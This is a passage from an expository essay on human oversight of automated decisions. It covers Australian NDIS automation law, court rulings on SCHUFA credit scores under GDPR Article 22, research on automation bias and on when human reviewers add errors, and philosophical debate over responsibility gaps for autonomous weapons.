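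The royal commission recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation in its services. Brennan and colleagues add that the commission was concerned about provisions that delegate decisions to computers without enough protection.

### Discretion and states of mind in disability support

Three years after the commission reported, Parliament debated a bill that would go further than existing laws. The National Disability Insurance Scheme, or NDIS, pays for support for people with permanent and significant disabilities. It had 774,456 participants in March 2026, according to the Parliamentary Library's *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026), a briefing for members of Parliament. The government introduced the bill on 14 May, mainly to slow the growth in the scheme's cost. The bill also included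 a power to automate administrative decisions.

iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* quotes the bill's explanatory memorandum, which defines an "evaluative determination" as exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement, or forming a state of mind. Under the bill as introduced, the head of the agency that runs the scheme could arrange for computer programs to take actions involving any of these. Brennan and colleagues knew of no earlier Australian law that expressly authorised automated systems to make discretionary decisions.

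The memorandum describes automating part of an action, such as a recommendation, while a person oversees the final decision. This supports a more modest reading of a program forming a state of mind, which otherwise sounds like an attempt to create a mind by law. The agency's chief executive would also have to write an operating procedure for such uses, which Brennan and colleagues describe as restricted to the objective elements of a decision. The government's own examples were claims and payments. Santow and Sacher agreed that automating simple decisions would be less worrying, much as a calculator is better than long division by hand.

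They objected that the bill did not confine the power to such cases. Its text did not require an ordinary member of staff to oversee the result. The minister could extend automation to any other provision of the NDIS Act, and if the provision involved judgement, he only had to be satisfied that doing so was "appropriate".

Correcting mistakes would also be difficult. If the program got something wrong, the chief executive could substitute a better decision, but could not delegate this power to staff and had no duty to consider every request. Brennan and colleagues also feared that people would lose access to ordinary internal review, because the Act does not let the chief executive review his or her own decisions, and they wanted the government to clarify this. The arrangement makes it very clear who can correct an error, but it is very doubtful that the chief executive would have time to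 do so. If only one participant in a thousand asked for a correction each year, there would be about three requests every working day, each with a file on someone's disability.

A new method of assessing what support people need raises the opposite problem to Pintarich's. Trained staff will interview each participant using a tool called I-CAN. Brennan and colleagues report that, under current plans, the assessor will not be able to change the budget and support plan that the tool generates, and can only ask for a new assessment with different inputs. The agency denied that this was an automated system, since people would carry out the assessments. Celantano had the power to waive the interest but did not think about doing so, whereas an I-CAN assessor might think carefully about someone's life and conclude that the plan is wrong, but have no power to change it. The assessor's mental process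 would not have produced the decision.

Parliament kept the power to automate when it passed the bill. On 1 July the House of Representatives added a duty to publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026). Advance notice is useful to advocacy groups, but it doesn't give participants anyone to talk to. The same amendments provide for an independent review in 2029, which must look at people's rights to review and appeal.

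The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) summarises the changes moved in the Senate on 18 August. None dealt specifically with automation, but they did include protections that Robodebt's targets lacked. The agency must now notify people of a debt and explain why it exists, give participants 28 days to respond, and then explain how and why it decided to recover the money. A computer could generate such an explanation, as it could generate Pintarich's letter, but a participant would at least see the grounds before having to pay.

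Parliament passed the bill on 19 August 2026, and it became law the next day, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Introduction into parliament*. The automation provisions were due to start a week later.

### One standard for the whole government

The Attorney-General's Department consulted on a general framework for automated decisions in late 2024. Brennan and colleagues noted that it had published neither a report nor recommendations by the end of May 2026. The government has since asked the Attorney-General to lead the development of a framework for federal agencies, as one of five priorities for AI safety. iTnews reports that the framework's aim is "fair, accurate and transparent government decision-making", which does not settle whether a person will have to make or check any particular kind of decision.

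Transparency alone would be a big change. In January 2026 the information commissioner's office published a study of the websites of 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions. Only four disclosed that they did so, and none had published a policy on how. Someone who doesn't know that a program refused her claim is unlikely to ask whether a person considered it.

Kate Chaney, a member of the House of Representatives, introduced the Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill on 7 September without waiting for the government's framework. According to her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), the bill would require agencies to disclose where they use automation, give people a fast and genuine right to review, and provide human oversight, with a power to override the system, for high-risk decisions. More than 80 per cent of the people she surveyed were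 uncomfortable with automated government decisions about them, but she surveyed her own constituents, so the figure may not hold for the country.

Her main example was a tool that classifies older people for aged-care funding. It became mandatory in November 2025, and assessors could not override it even when it put someone whose health had deteriorated in a lower category. People made 834 requests for internal review, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman began an investigation. The Senate passed a bill that would require such tools to support assessors' professional judgement instead of replacing it. According to Chaney, the eventual fix covers only "clearly incorrect" results in aged care.

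That limit matters where officials have discretion. A pension that is 73 marks too low is clearly incorrect, but a support plan that gives someone six hours of help a week when a careful assessor would have given nine may not be, because the law does not fix the number of hours. Chaney's broader power of override could cover such a case if the person holding it has enough time to form her own view. Much the same problem has arisen in European law with credit scores that bank staff almost always follow.

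## The credit score: when a person who signs has decided

A woman known in the court papers as OQ was refused a loan after the lender received negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private German company that estimates how likely people are to do things such as repay a loan. To produce a score, SCHUFA groups a person with others who share certain characteristics and assumes that the person will behave as they did. OQ asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held about her and to erase some entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but it treated the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the actual decisions.

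The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint in 2020. OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether SCHUFA had been making decisions. The CJEU ruled in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The Australian judges in Pintarich's case had argued about whether a decision needs a mental process. In OQ's case the lender had formally refused the loan, but the Court found that SCHUFA could have made a decision earlier, when it calculated the score.

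### Article 22 and the gap between agency and bank

The rule at issue was Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people a right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Court treated this as a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can breach it even if nobody objects.

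There are three exceptions. An organisation may automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. In each case she must at least be able to give her point of view, contest the result and get a human to intervene.

OQ's case was the Court's first chance to interpret Article 22, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). The judges split the article into three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must affect the person significantly. The GDPR does not define "decision", but under its preamble a decision "may include a measure", and the judges thought this broad enough to cover a calculated probability. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA calculated its scores automatically. On the third condition,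 the Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases when the score is too low.

The Court asked whether the score was automated, not whether the refusal was, so it did not have to examine what the bank's employee did with the file. It considered her only once, when it used her habit of following scores as evidence that the score had a significant effect. Her signature could not take the case outside Article 22, because the decision in question was the score, which came before she signed.

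The Court's main reason for reading the article this way was to close a loophole. A person subject to an automated decision is entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved". If the score were only a preparatory step, OQ could not demand this information from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision. She might demand it from the bank, but the bank generally wouldn't have it. Each company could truthfully tell her to ask the other, as the railway and its software supplier might after an accident.

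The result is still slightly odd. Suppose SCHUFA sends the same mediocre score to two banks. The first refuses everyone below a fixed threshold, while the second has an adviser who reads payslips and lends to a third of the applicants below it. SCHUFA may then have made a decision about the applicant at the first bank but not at the second, although it did the same thing both times and may not know how either bank works. This is easier to accept on Grothe-Hammer's view that an output becomes a decision when people treat it as one, but harder if SCHUFA is supposed to know in advance whether it is breaking the law.

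Treating the score as a decision doesn't relieve the bank of responsibility for refusing the loan. The agency has to explain the score, and the bank can still be asked why it relied on it.

### Proving that the score was decisive

The Court left the judges in Wiesbaden to decide whether German law contained a valid exception. It also relied on their finding about what banks do. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* stresses that the Court did not presume that lenders in general do the same. Hoffmann (2023), in *Datenschutzrechtliche Grenzen für das „Scoring“*, noted within days that nobody knew when a score would stop being decisive or how anyone could prove it.

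German appeal courts have set a high threshold for claims under Article 22. OLG München's *Hinweisbeschluss v. 14.07.2025* (2025) required a claimant to show concretely that a company had based its decision in his case solely, or at least mainly, on the score. The following January, OLG Bamberg's *Keine Ansprüche gegen Auskunftei aufgrund der automatischen Erstellung eines Score-Werts* (2026) went further and held that Article 22 gives a claim only if the automated decision takes effect without a third party intervening on its own responsibility. If a clerk's signature counts as intervening, this ruling reopens the loophole that the CJEU had closed.

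Four people asked SCHUFA in 2023 how it calculated their scores, and an appeal court in Dresden ordered it to tell them more, including how it weighted the factors. On 21 October 2026, the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, set those orders aside because the Dresden court had not established that the scores were decisive for anyone's contract. Claimants have to prove this, but according to dpa-AFX's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026), they need only show that SCHUFA sent a company their score and that an unfavourable decision soon followed. The court will then presume that the score was decisive. Reuters' *Schufa erzielt am BGH Teilerfolg über Auskunftspflicht* (2026) reports that the judges also found SCHUFA's explanations in 2023 inadequate.

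The Berlin lawyer Beata Hubrig compares this presumption to inferring lightning from thunder. In *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (2026), she welcomes it because a rejected customer cannot see how the bank reached its decision, but she objects that people learn how the scoring works only after they have been refused a loan or a flat. She objects to the law more than to the judges' logic. If a score becomes a decision through what a lender does with it, nobody has yet decided anything about a person whose stored score no lender has used. That person may still have a good reason to want to correct it before applying for a loan.

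A new German provision on scoring takes effect on 20 November 2026. Reuters reports that the duty to explain scores will no longer depend on whether someone has lost a contract. Hubrig expects the old threshold to survive, and the finanzen.net consumer guide *Verbraucher aufgepasst* (2026) likewise describes a duty that applies where a score has a decisive influence on a company's decision. Both readings could be right if the duty applies where companies generally rely on the score, whether or not it harmed the particular applicant.

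From the same day, German consumers can demand that a person review a credit check that relied on automated data processing. This right comes from an EU directive on consumer credit. According to the European Parliament's summary, it applies whenever the check "involves" automated processing, so a lender cannot avoid it by having an employee sign the refusal.

*Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) describes the case of an Austrian woman who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The contract cost 10 euros a month, and her credit score was good. The CJEU held in February 2025 that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the agency had used her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. Without that explanation, a human reviewer would have little to discuss with her.

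The European Commission has since proposed rewriting Article 22. A draft from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop the change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups.

### Meaningful involvement and the ability to intervene

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has now replaced Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision counts as solely automated if nobody played a meaningful part in making it. The new rules came fully into force on 5 February 2026. The bank employee's role matters again, because a court now has to ask what she contributed.

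The Act does not define "meaningful". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person. That makes it harder to treat an employee who copies a credit score into a refusal as meaningfully involved. Ministers can also make regulations, with Parliament's approval, listing cases that do or do not count as meaningful involvement. The test for the intelligence services is much weaker. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if nobody has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them, so a decision would not count as entirely automated if an officer could intervene but never does.

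Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the wider change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". A British lender may now automate most significant decisions without fitting them into one of the old exceptions. It must inform people about such decisions, let them make representations and contest the result, and provide human intervention if they ask. Tighter limits remain for sensitive information such as health data. The Public Law Project's *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee* objected that people would lose the right not to have computers make significant decisions about them without meaningful human involvement.

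LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's local authorities, points out that human review has two functions in these rules. It helps determine whether a decision is solely automated, and organisations must also offer it. If a lender involves an employee meaningfully before refusing an applicant, the decision is therefore no longer solely automated, and the applicant loses the specific right to have someone review it afterwards. LOTI notes that other duties of review may still apply. But the applicant who most needs a second review may be one whose first reviewer took care and still made a mistake.

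The EU's AI Act classes software that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except software used to detect fraud. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop the system. A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

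These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. EU governments confirmed their agreement to a package of changes on 13 May, according to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*. The package is now law, and the *National Law Review*'s *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027, which covers credit scoring, and 2 August 2028, which covers AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

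Article 14 does not depend on who made the decision, so it avoids the puzzle of the two banks. Its weakness is that it mostly concerns what overseers are able to do. A lender could buy a system with clear explanations and a large override button, train its staff, and still find that they approve nearly everything.

However, near-total agreement with a system doesn't prove that its reviewers are failing, because a careful reviewer of a very accurate system would also agree with it nearly all the time. Whether she improves the results depends on which outputs she changes.

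### Why reviewers follow the machine

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight task, some with the help of a computer that was usually right. Students with the computer noticed only 59 per cent of the events it failed to point out, while students without it noticed 97 per cent of the same events. When the computer gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about two-thirds of the time, although their gauges showed it was wrong.

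Loan officers' experience gives them only limited protection against the bias seen in the simulator students. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) and concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. If so, Article 14's emphasis on awareness is unlikely to achieve much by itself. Diligent people can develop the bias too. Someone who checks 200 recommendations and finds nothing wrong reasonably learns that checking is rarely worth the effort, even though the next one may be wrong.

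One large experiment is especially close to OQ's case. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Alexia Gaudeul, Ottla Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The participants made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system that was discriminatory in some versions and designed to be fair in others. They were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In later interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and their answers suggested a need for guidance on when to override a recommendation.

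People may defer to advice in general, and not especially to machines. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, 2023) reports three Dutch experiments in which participants received the same prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert. The researchers found no sign that people followed the algorithm more readily, including in the third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants. That experiment took place shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had used a discriminatory algorithm to look for benefit fraud, which may have made civil servants more suspicious of algorithms than usual. The distinction hardly matters to a rejected applicant, because a reviewer who defers to the score isn't checking it, even if they would defer equally to a senior colleague.

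*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 such policies and argues that people mostly cannot do what the policies ask of them. It also argues that the policies make it easier to adopt flawed systems. An agency can defend an algorithm too unreliable to use alone by saying that a person has the last word, and officials and suppliers can then shift responsibility to that person. Responsibility may have shifted in a similar way to the operator of a self-driving test car. Green would require an agency to show that using an algorithm is appropriate and that its proposed oversight works, and to submit this justification to public review before adopting the system.

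His first claim is about evidence and can be checked case by case. The second is harder to test, because nobody can observe which systems governments would have adopted without the promise of oversight. Still, the mechanism is plausible, since SCHUFA itself answered OQ by saying that people at the banks made the decisions.

Reviewers have also helped in some cases. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on a child welfare hotline see a computer-generated risk score when they decide whether to investigate a report that a child may be in danger. For a time, a technical fault made the system display some wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova compared the displayed scores with the correct ones. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score behind it was wrong, even where they needed a supervisor's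 approval to override it.

In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues examined four years of decisions at the same hotline. If the workers had followed the algorithm alone, the share of reports investigated would have differed by 20 percentage points between Black and white children. Their actual decisions reduced the gap to 9 points. The effect on accuracy was less clear, and a smaller gap does not show that each decision was better. Still, both studies are evidence against the view that reviewers only rubber-stamp the score. The hotline workers had heard the caller's story and could look up the family's records, so they had other information to compare with the score.

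Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people and AI working together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them tended to help in tasks where people outperformed the AI and to hurt where the AI outperformed people. Adding a human reviewer therefore looks least promising for systems that outperform people, which are the ones lenders have the best reason to buy.

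### When a reviewer adds errors

Arithmetic explains much of this pattern. In an invented example, a lender's system makes recommendations on 1,000 loan applications, and 50 of them are wrong, perhaps because the system has confused two people with the same name. A reviewer checks all 1,000 and corrects 20 of the errors, leaving 30. But she also wrongly overturns 3 per cent of the 950 correct recommendations, which adds 28.5 errors on average. Her review therefore raises the expected number of errors from 50 to 58.5, even though she leaves 97 per cent of the correct recommendations alone.

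If she wrongly overturns only 1 per cent, she adds 9.5 errors and the total falls to 39.5. She breaks even at about 2.1 per cent, where she introduces as many errors as the 20 she corrects.

More generally, let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of right outputs that she wrongly overturns. The error rate after review is *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*. Review reduces errors only if *c*/*f* is greater than (1 − *e*)/*e*. When 5 per cent of outputs are wrong, she must be more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong output as a right one. With a better system that makes only 10 errors in 1,000, she must be more than 99 times as likely. The reviewer who cut the errors to 39.5 would increase this system's errors from 10 to 15.9, because she would correct 4 and introduce 9.9.

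Counting errors in this way treats them as equally bad. A lender might accept 58.5 small errors if the 20 that the reviewer corrected would have made families lose their homes. Errors in credit scoring are also hard to count. A score is a probability, so a default by an applicant with an excellent score does not show that the score was wrong. And an applicant the bank refuses never gets the chance to show that she would have repaid.

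The same reviewer can be much more useful if she reads only the contested files. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 applicants contest their results and that 30 of them are right to do so. Even the less careful reviewer, who catches 40 per cent of errors and wrongly overturns 3 per cent of correct results, would correct 12 errors and add 2.1. The total number of errors would fall from 50 to 40.1. This is a reason to value the right to contest a decision more than a routine signature. But this right helps only if applicants know enough to contest the decisions that are wrong, and it does nothing about loans that the system wrongly grants, since those borrowers have no reason to complain.

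### What a reviewer needs

Handling only contested files also leaves more time for each. An employee who signs off 300 refusals in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each, which may be enough to notice a missing date of birth but not to telephone an employer. If the bank also measures her by how many files she closes, taking time to check a doubtful one will count against her.

Having time is of little use to the person who signs if she sees only the score. To catch a case where the system has confused two people, she needs their addresses and payment histories, and preferably the applicant's own account. An explanation of the score helps her see which entry lowered it, but it comes from the same system and may repeat the same mistake. The bank could keep her judgment independent by having her assess the file before she sees the score, though this takes longer and gives up some of the savings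 that led the bank to automate.

She also needs authority to change the outcome. The I-CAN assessors in Australia can disagree with a support plan but cannot alter it. A bank employee may have the formal power to approve a loan but know that her manager will ask about it if the borrower defaults, and that nobody will ask about a good customer she turned away. The hotline workers in Allegheny County overrode wrong scores even though a supervisor had to agree, so needing approval does not necessarily make authority worthless. Whether the supervisor ever gives approval matters more than whether it is required.

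A reviewer who knows a lot about lending may still be bad at telling the system's wrong outputs from its right ones. A bank could measure this skill by mixing files with known errors into the ordinary work, much as airports insert images of weapons into X-ray scans to test their screeners. This would give it estimates of both *c* and *f*. Recording only how often a reviewer overrides the system would not be enough, because she could raise that figure by overriding it at random.

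## Autonomous weapons: whether anyone is responsible

With some weapons, nobody looks at the target before the attack. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (Anews, 2026) describes an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. The weapon compares its sensor data with a stored description of a target, so the operator may not know exactly what it will hit, when or where. It need not use artificial intelligence, and a drone whose pilot chooses every target is not autonomous in this sense.

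Suppose Major Weiss's battalion is under fire from guns that enemy crews tow into position at night. At nine in the evening she launches a drone that will circle for six hours over an area of 12 by 8 kilometres and attack any towed gun it detects. In tests, it hit the wrong target once in every 400 attacks. Its software keeps learning, and after several weeks in the field it gives more weight to how a vehicle moves and less to its outline, which helps it find guns under camouflage nets. At two in the morning the drone destroys a tractor pulling a water tank and kills a farmer and his two daughters. Neither the manufacturer nor the major was careless. The manufacturer had disclosed both the error rate and the learning, and the major had checked that a curfew was in force and had reports that the villagers had left.

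### Why nobody seems to be responsible

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, started with ordinary machines. An operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator, because it describes what the machine will do. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. If a man burns down his house with a candle that works as candles normally do, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

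Nobody can write such a manual for a machine that keeps learning while in use. Matthias gives the example of lifts in a 90-storey tower that adapt to the traffic. If the 34th floor hosts a week-long conference, the lifts have to learn to wait there and then unlearn it afterwards. They learn by trial and error, so errors are part of how they work, not a defect. One day a lift leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may have a mathematical proof that waiting times will eventually reach a minimum, but it could not have predicted or prevented this wait.

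Matthias thought that society could not do without learning machines and would have to adapt its morals and laws to the gap. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, drew a harsher conclusion about weapons. He imagined an aircraft controlled by artificial intelligence that correctly identifies soldiers who have laid down their arms and bombs them anyway, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A person who did this would face trial for a war crime, and Sparrow asked who should be tried when a machine does it.

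Together, the two arguments run as follows:

1. An army may use a type of weapon only if it is normally possible to hold someone justly responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. It is just to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and could have foreseen it.
3. The programmers of a weapon that learns and selects its own targets do not have this control and foresight.
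4. The commander who launches the weapon does not have them either.
5. The weapon cannot be responsible, because nobody can punish it.
6. There are no other candidates.
7. Therefore nobody is responsible for the deaths, and armies may not use such weapons.

Sparrow regards premise 1 as the least that armies owe their enemies. He argues that killing people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them "like vermin", and that their relatives are entitled to know who is responsible and the reasons for the killing. The laws of war would also lose much of their force if there were nobody to prosecute. He accepts that an occasional accident is nobody's fault, but he objects to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible, including anti-personnel mines.

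Sparrow excuses the programmers if they have warned buyers that the weapon may attack the wrong targets, because whoever uses it then takes on the risk. The more a weapon learns from its surroundings, the less its makers can predict what it will do, and Sparrow compares them to parents whose children have left home. He rules out holding the machine responsible because punishment requires suffering that could move others to sympathy. A machine that could suffer in this way would be a moral person, so sending it into battle would still put a person in danger. Sparrow does not separately defend premise 6, that there are no other candidates.

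### A risk the commander knew about

The simplest reply is that Major Weiss is responsible, which denies premise 4. She launched the drone knowing that it sometimes hits the wrong target. Artillery officers accept a similar risk, and Sparrow agrees that they are responsible when a shell lands in the wrong place. He also agrees that the comparison may hold for an autonomous weapon, if its autonomy means only that people cannot reliably predict what it will do.

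This concession makes the tractor a difficult case for Sparrow. The drone misclassified a shape and a movement, and nothing suggests that it weighed reasons as his imaginary aircraft did. By his own standard, it is closer to a shell than to a soldier, so the major remains responsible. Sparrow thinks a commander stops being responsible once a machine really chooses its own targets. But that depends on a sense in which the machine could have done otherwise, and he admits that this must remain "somewhat mysterious".

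Sparrow also compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. A child assassin might kill a particular enemy more reliably than a bomb dropped from a great height, but the commander does not control the child as he controls the bomb, and the child is too young to bear full responsibility. Sparrow concludes that when child armies kill civilians, nobody is responsible for the deaths. Many people would disagree, because the commander who armed the children seems responsible. In 2012 the International Criminal Court convicted the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga of recruiting children and using them in the fighting, and the verdict did not depend on whom the children had killed. Under a similar rule for weapons, courts could punish officers for deploying a system they should not have used, without needing a theory of how the system makes choices.

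An error rate of one in 400 was enough for the major to decide whether the risk was worth taking. Matthias would object that an error rate is not a guarantee, so it can't settle who is responsible for a particular error, but soldiers rarely have guarantees about anything.

*Are we heading towards a post-responsibility era?* (Oxford Uehiro Centre, 2022) raises a better objection. A decision to risk a bad outcome may not be enough for genuine moral responsibility if it was justified and neither negligent nor reckless. The driver who knew he had epilepsy took a risk he should not have taken, whereas the major may have chosen the best option available. Suppose that in 400 attacks pilots would hit the wrong target four times on average, and the drone once. Blaming the major for the tractor then means blaming her for choosing the option that would hit the wrong target less often.

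A commander who knows the risk is responsible for taking it, but she deserves blame for the deaths only if she should not have taken it. If Major Weiss had heard that farmers were breaking the curfew to fetch water, there would be no responsibility gap. The argument for a gap is most plausible when the weapon works well and the commander is careful.

Those are also the cases in which premise 1 is hardest to accept. Taken strictly, it requires the army to send the pilots and accept three more wrongful attacks so that someone can be held responsible. Even then, there might be no one to hold responsible, because a pilot can make an excusable mistake in the dark. Sparrow could answer that respect for the enemy does not depend on the number of wrongful attacks, but the people the pilots would have killed by mistake might disagree.

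Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, offer another way to fill the gap. They agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for everything done in a war, and suggest that a person of high standing could volunteer in advance to be responsible for whatever the weapon does, which they call "blank check" responsibility. A general who has agreed to this can't complain that it is unfair to hold her responsible, and she has a strong reason to insist on thorough tests. But agreeing to take the blame does not make someone blameworthy, just as a mother who pays her son's speeding fine is not to blame for his speeding. The general's responsibility looks more like liability than moral responsibility.

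### Too many people who owe an answer

According to Maximilian Kiener's *AI and Responsibility* (2024), the difficulty is that too many people are responsible. Kiener is referring to what he calls strict moral answerability. People are answerable for a harm if others can reasonably ask them to explain their actions and, where appropriate, to acknowledge their part or apologise. This answerability is strict because it does not require fault. A person need only have caused or contributed to the harm and had an obligation to guard against harm of that type. Premise 2 is false for this kind of responsibility, because a person can be answerable for something she could neither control nor foresee.

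Kiener's main example, taken from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be appalling if he shrugged and called it bad luck. He owes the parents an account of what happened, even if he can only say that he took every care and it was not enough. Kiener explains this with the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that a reason still applies after someone fails to act on it. A father who doesn't take his children to the beach today has a reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologise. The driver can't undo the death, but answering the parents is part of the next best thing, and refusing would wrong them again.

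Small contributions also count. The tractor strike needed both the software's new emphasis on movement and the major's choice of area. Kiener holds that everyone who contributes in this way is answerable, although those who contributed more may have a stronger duty to answer. Someone whose preparations played no part is not answerable, so if another officer had a second drone ready in case the first failed, she would owe the family no answer for the strike. Many people are still answerable, including the engineers who designed the learning, the testers, the officials who approved the weapon, whoever reported that the village was empty, and the major.

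Kiener admits that this creates a dilemma, because demanding answers from everyone is impractical and picking out a few people is arbitrary and unjust. He suggests that someone can volunteer to take responsibility. Critics object that nobody can create responsibility out of nothing, but he can reply that the volunteer was already answerable and is only permitting others to come to her first. This account also improves on the blank cheque, provided that the general who signs it had some part in the weapon's use. Pelin Kasar (2025) likewise accepts that the problem is real but denies that it is a gap.

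A critic can object that even when people answer for what a system did, there is still nobody to blame. Kiener asks why anyone would need blame once a fair system of answering exists, except where an inquiry finds somebody at fault. This is persuasive for the tractor, because if a thorough inquiry finds no fault, a trial would have no wrongdoing to judge. It is less persuasive for Sparrow's aircraft, which killed surrendering soldiers for reasons that would be criminal in a person. The soldiers' families might well feel that twenty careful engineers explaining their precautions had not addressed what was wrong with the killings.

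### Gaps without machines

Responsibility gaps also arise without learning machines. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, defines a gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility the leading theories can assign and how much people strongly feel someone should bear. One of his examples is a ferry that sank in the English Channel in March 1987, drowning nearly 200 people. The official inquiry found that the company had been extremely sloppy, but the courts found no individual seriously enough at fault to receive what might have seemed a fitting penalty.

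Another of his examples is a committee that votes on a pay cut, and something similar could happen on a military targeting board. Suppose three officers may approve a strike only if a majority answers yes to each of three questions: whether the vehicle is military, whether the expected harm to civilians is acceptable, and whether the troops have taken enough precautions. If each officer says no to a different question, every question passes by two votes to one. The board then approves a strike that all three officers would have rejected, and each can truthfully say she did not want it.

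Demirtas (2023) argues in *Responsibility Internalism and Responsibility for AI* that the responsibility gap exists but is neither new nor worrying. On his view, moral responsibility depends only on factors internal to a person, not on the consequences of their actions. What an AI system does is at best one of those consequences, so nobody is responsible for it. By the same reasoning, an artillery officer is responsible for deciding to fire but not for where the shell lands. Demirtas adds that it can still be just to punish people, hold them accountable or require them to make reparations when an AI system causes harm. If that is right, Sparrow's premise 1 is mistaken, since an army can do without moral responsibility for deaths as long as it has these other practices.

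This view easily explains why a court might punish an officer for a reckless launch even if the drone hits nothing. It explains less easily why the court should punish the officer more severely if three people die, as criminal courts commonly do. Some philosophers accept that the difference is just luck. *Responsibility gaps and technology* (2024) traces the whole debate to an older disagreement about the importance of reactions such as resentment, and locates the problem in how people think about responsibility, not in the machines.

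A gap in responsibility can do harm even if it is not new. Britain created an offence of corporate manslaughter in 2007, partly because prosecutions after disasters such as the ferry's had failed. The new offence addressed the gap by letting courts convict an organisation, rather than by identifying a previously overlooked guilty individual.

Da Silva also discusses conditions proposed by the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, under which there is a responsibility gap only if a person who had done what the machine did would have been responsible for it. Sparrow's aircraft clearly meets this condition, but the drone may not, because a human observer who mistook a tractor for a gun at two in the morning might have had a good excuse. If so, the farmer's death is a terrible accident, and the army should treat it as it would an honest mistake by a soldier.

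John Danaher, a legal philosopher, argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. In a tragic choice, every option wrongs somebody, and whoever decides may feel guilty for years. Letting a machine decide could spare people that burden. For example, an air-defence system might have one interceptor left while one missile is heading for a school and another for a hospital. Few people would want to make that choice, and it is not obvious that the victims gain anything if someone has to. But somebody probably set the system's priorities in advance, and may have made the tragic choice then. Danaher's argument also does not apply to the tractor, because sparing the farmer would have wronged nobody.

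These replies concern different things that might be missing after a strike. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) distinguish four gaps:

- In a culpability gap, no person deserves blame for the harm.
- In a moral accountability gap, people are less able to reflect on their own behaviour and explain that of others. Major Weiss cannot tell the family why the drone attacked the tractor.
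- In a public accountability gap, citizens cannot get reasons from the institutions that act on their behalf. The ministry might refuse to release the sensor images, or might not understand them.
- An active responsibility gap concerns future harm. Engineers and officers may not see how their own work relates to what the machine does, so they do too little to make it safe.

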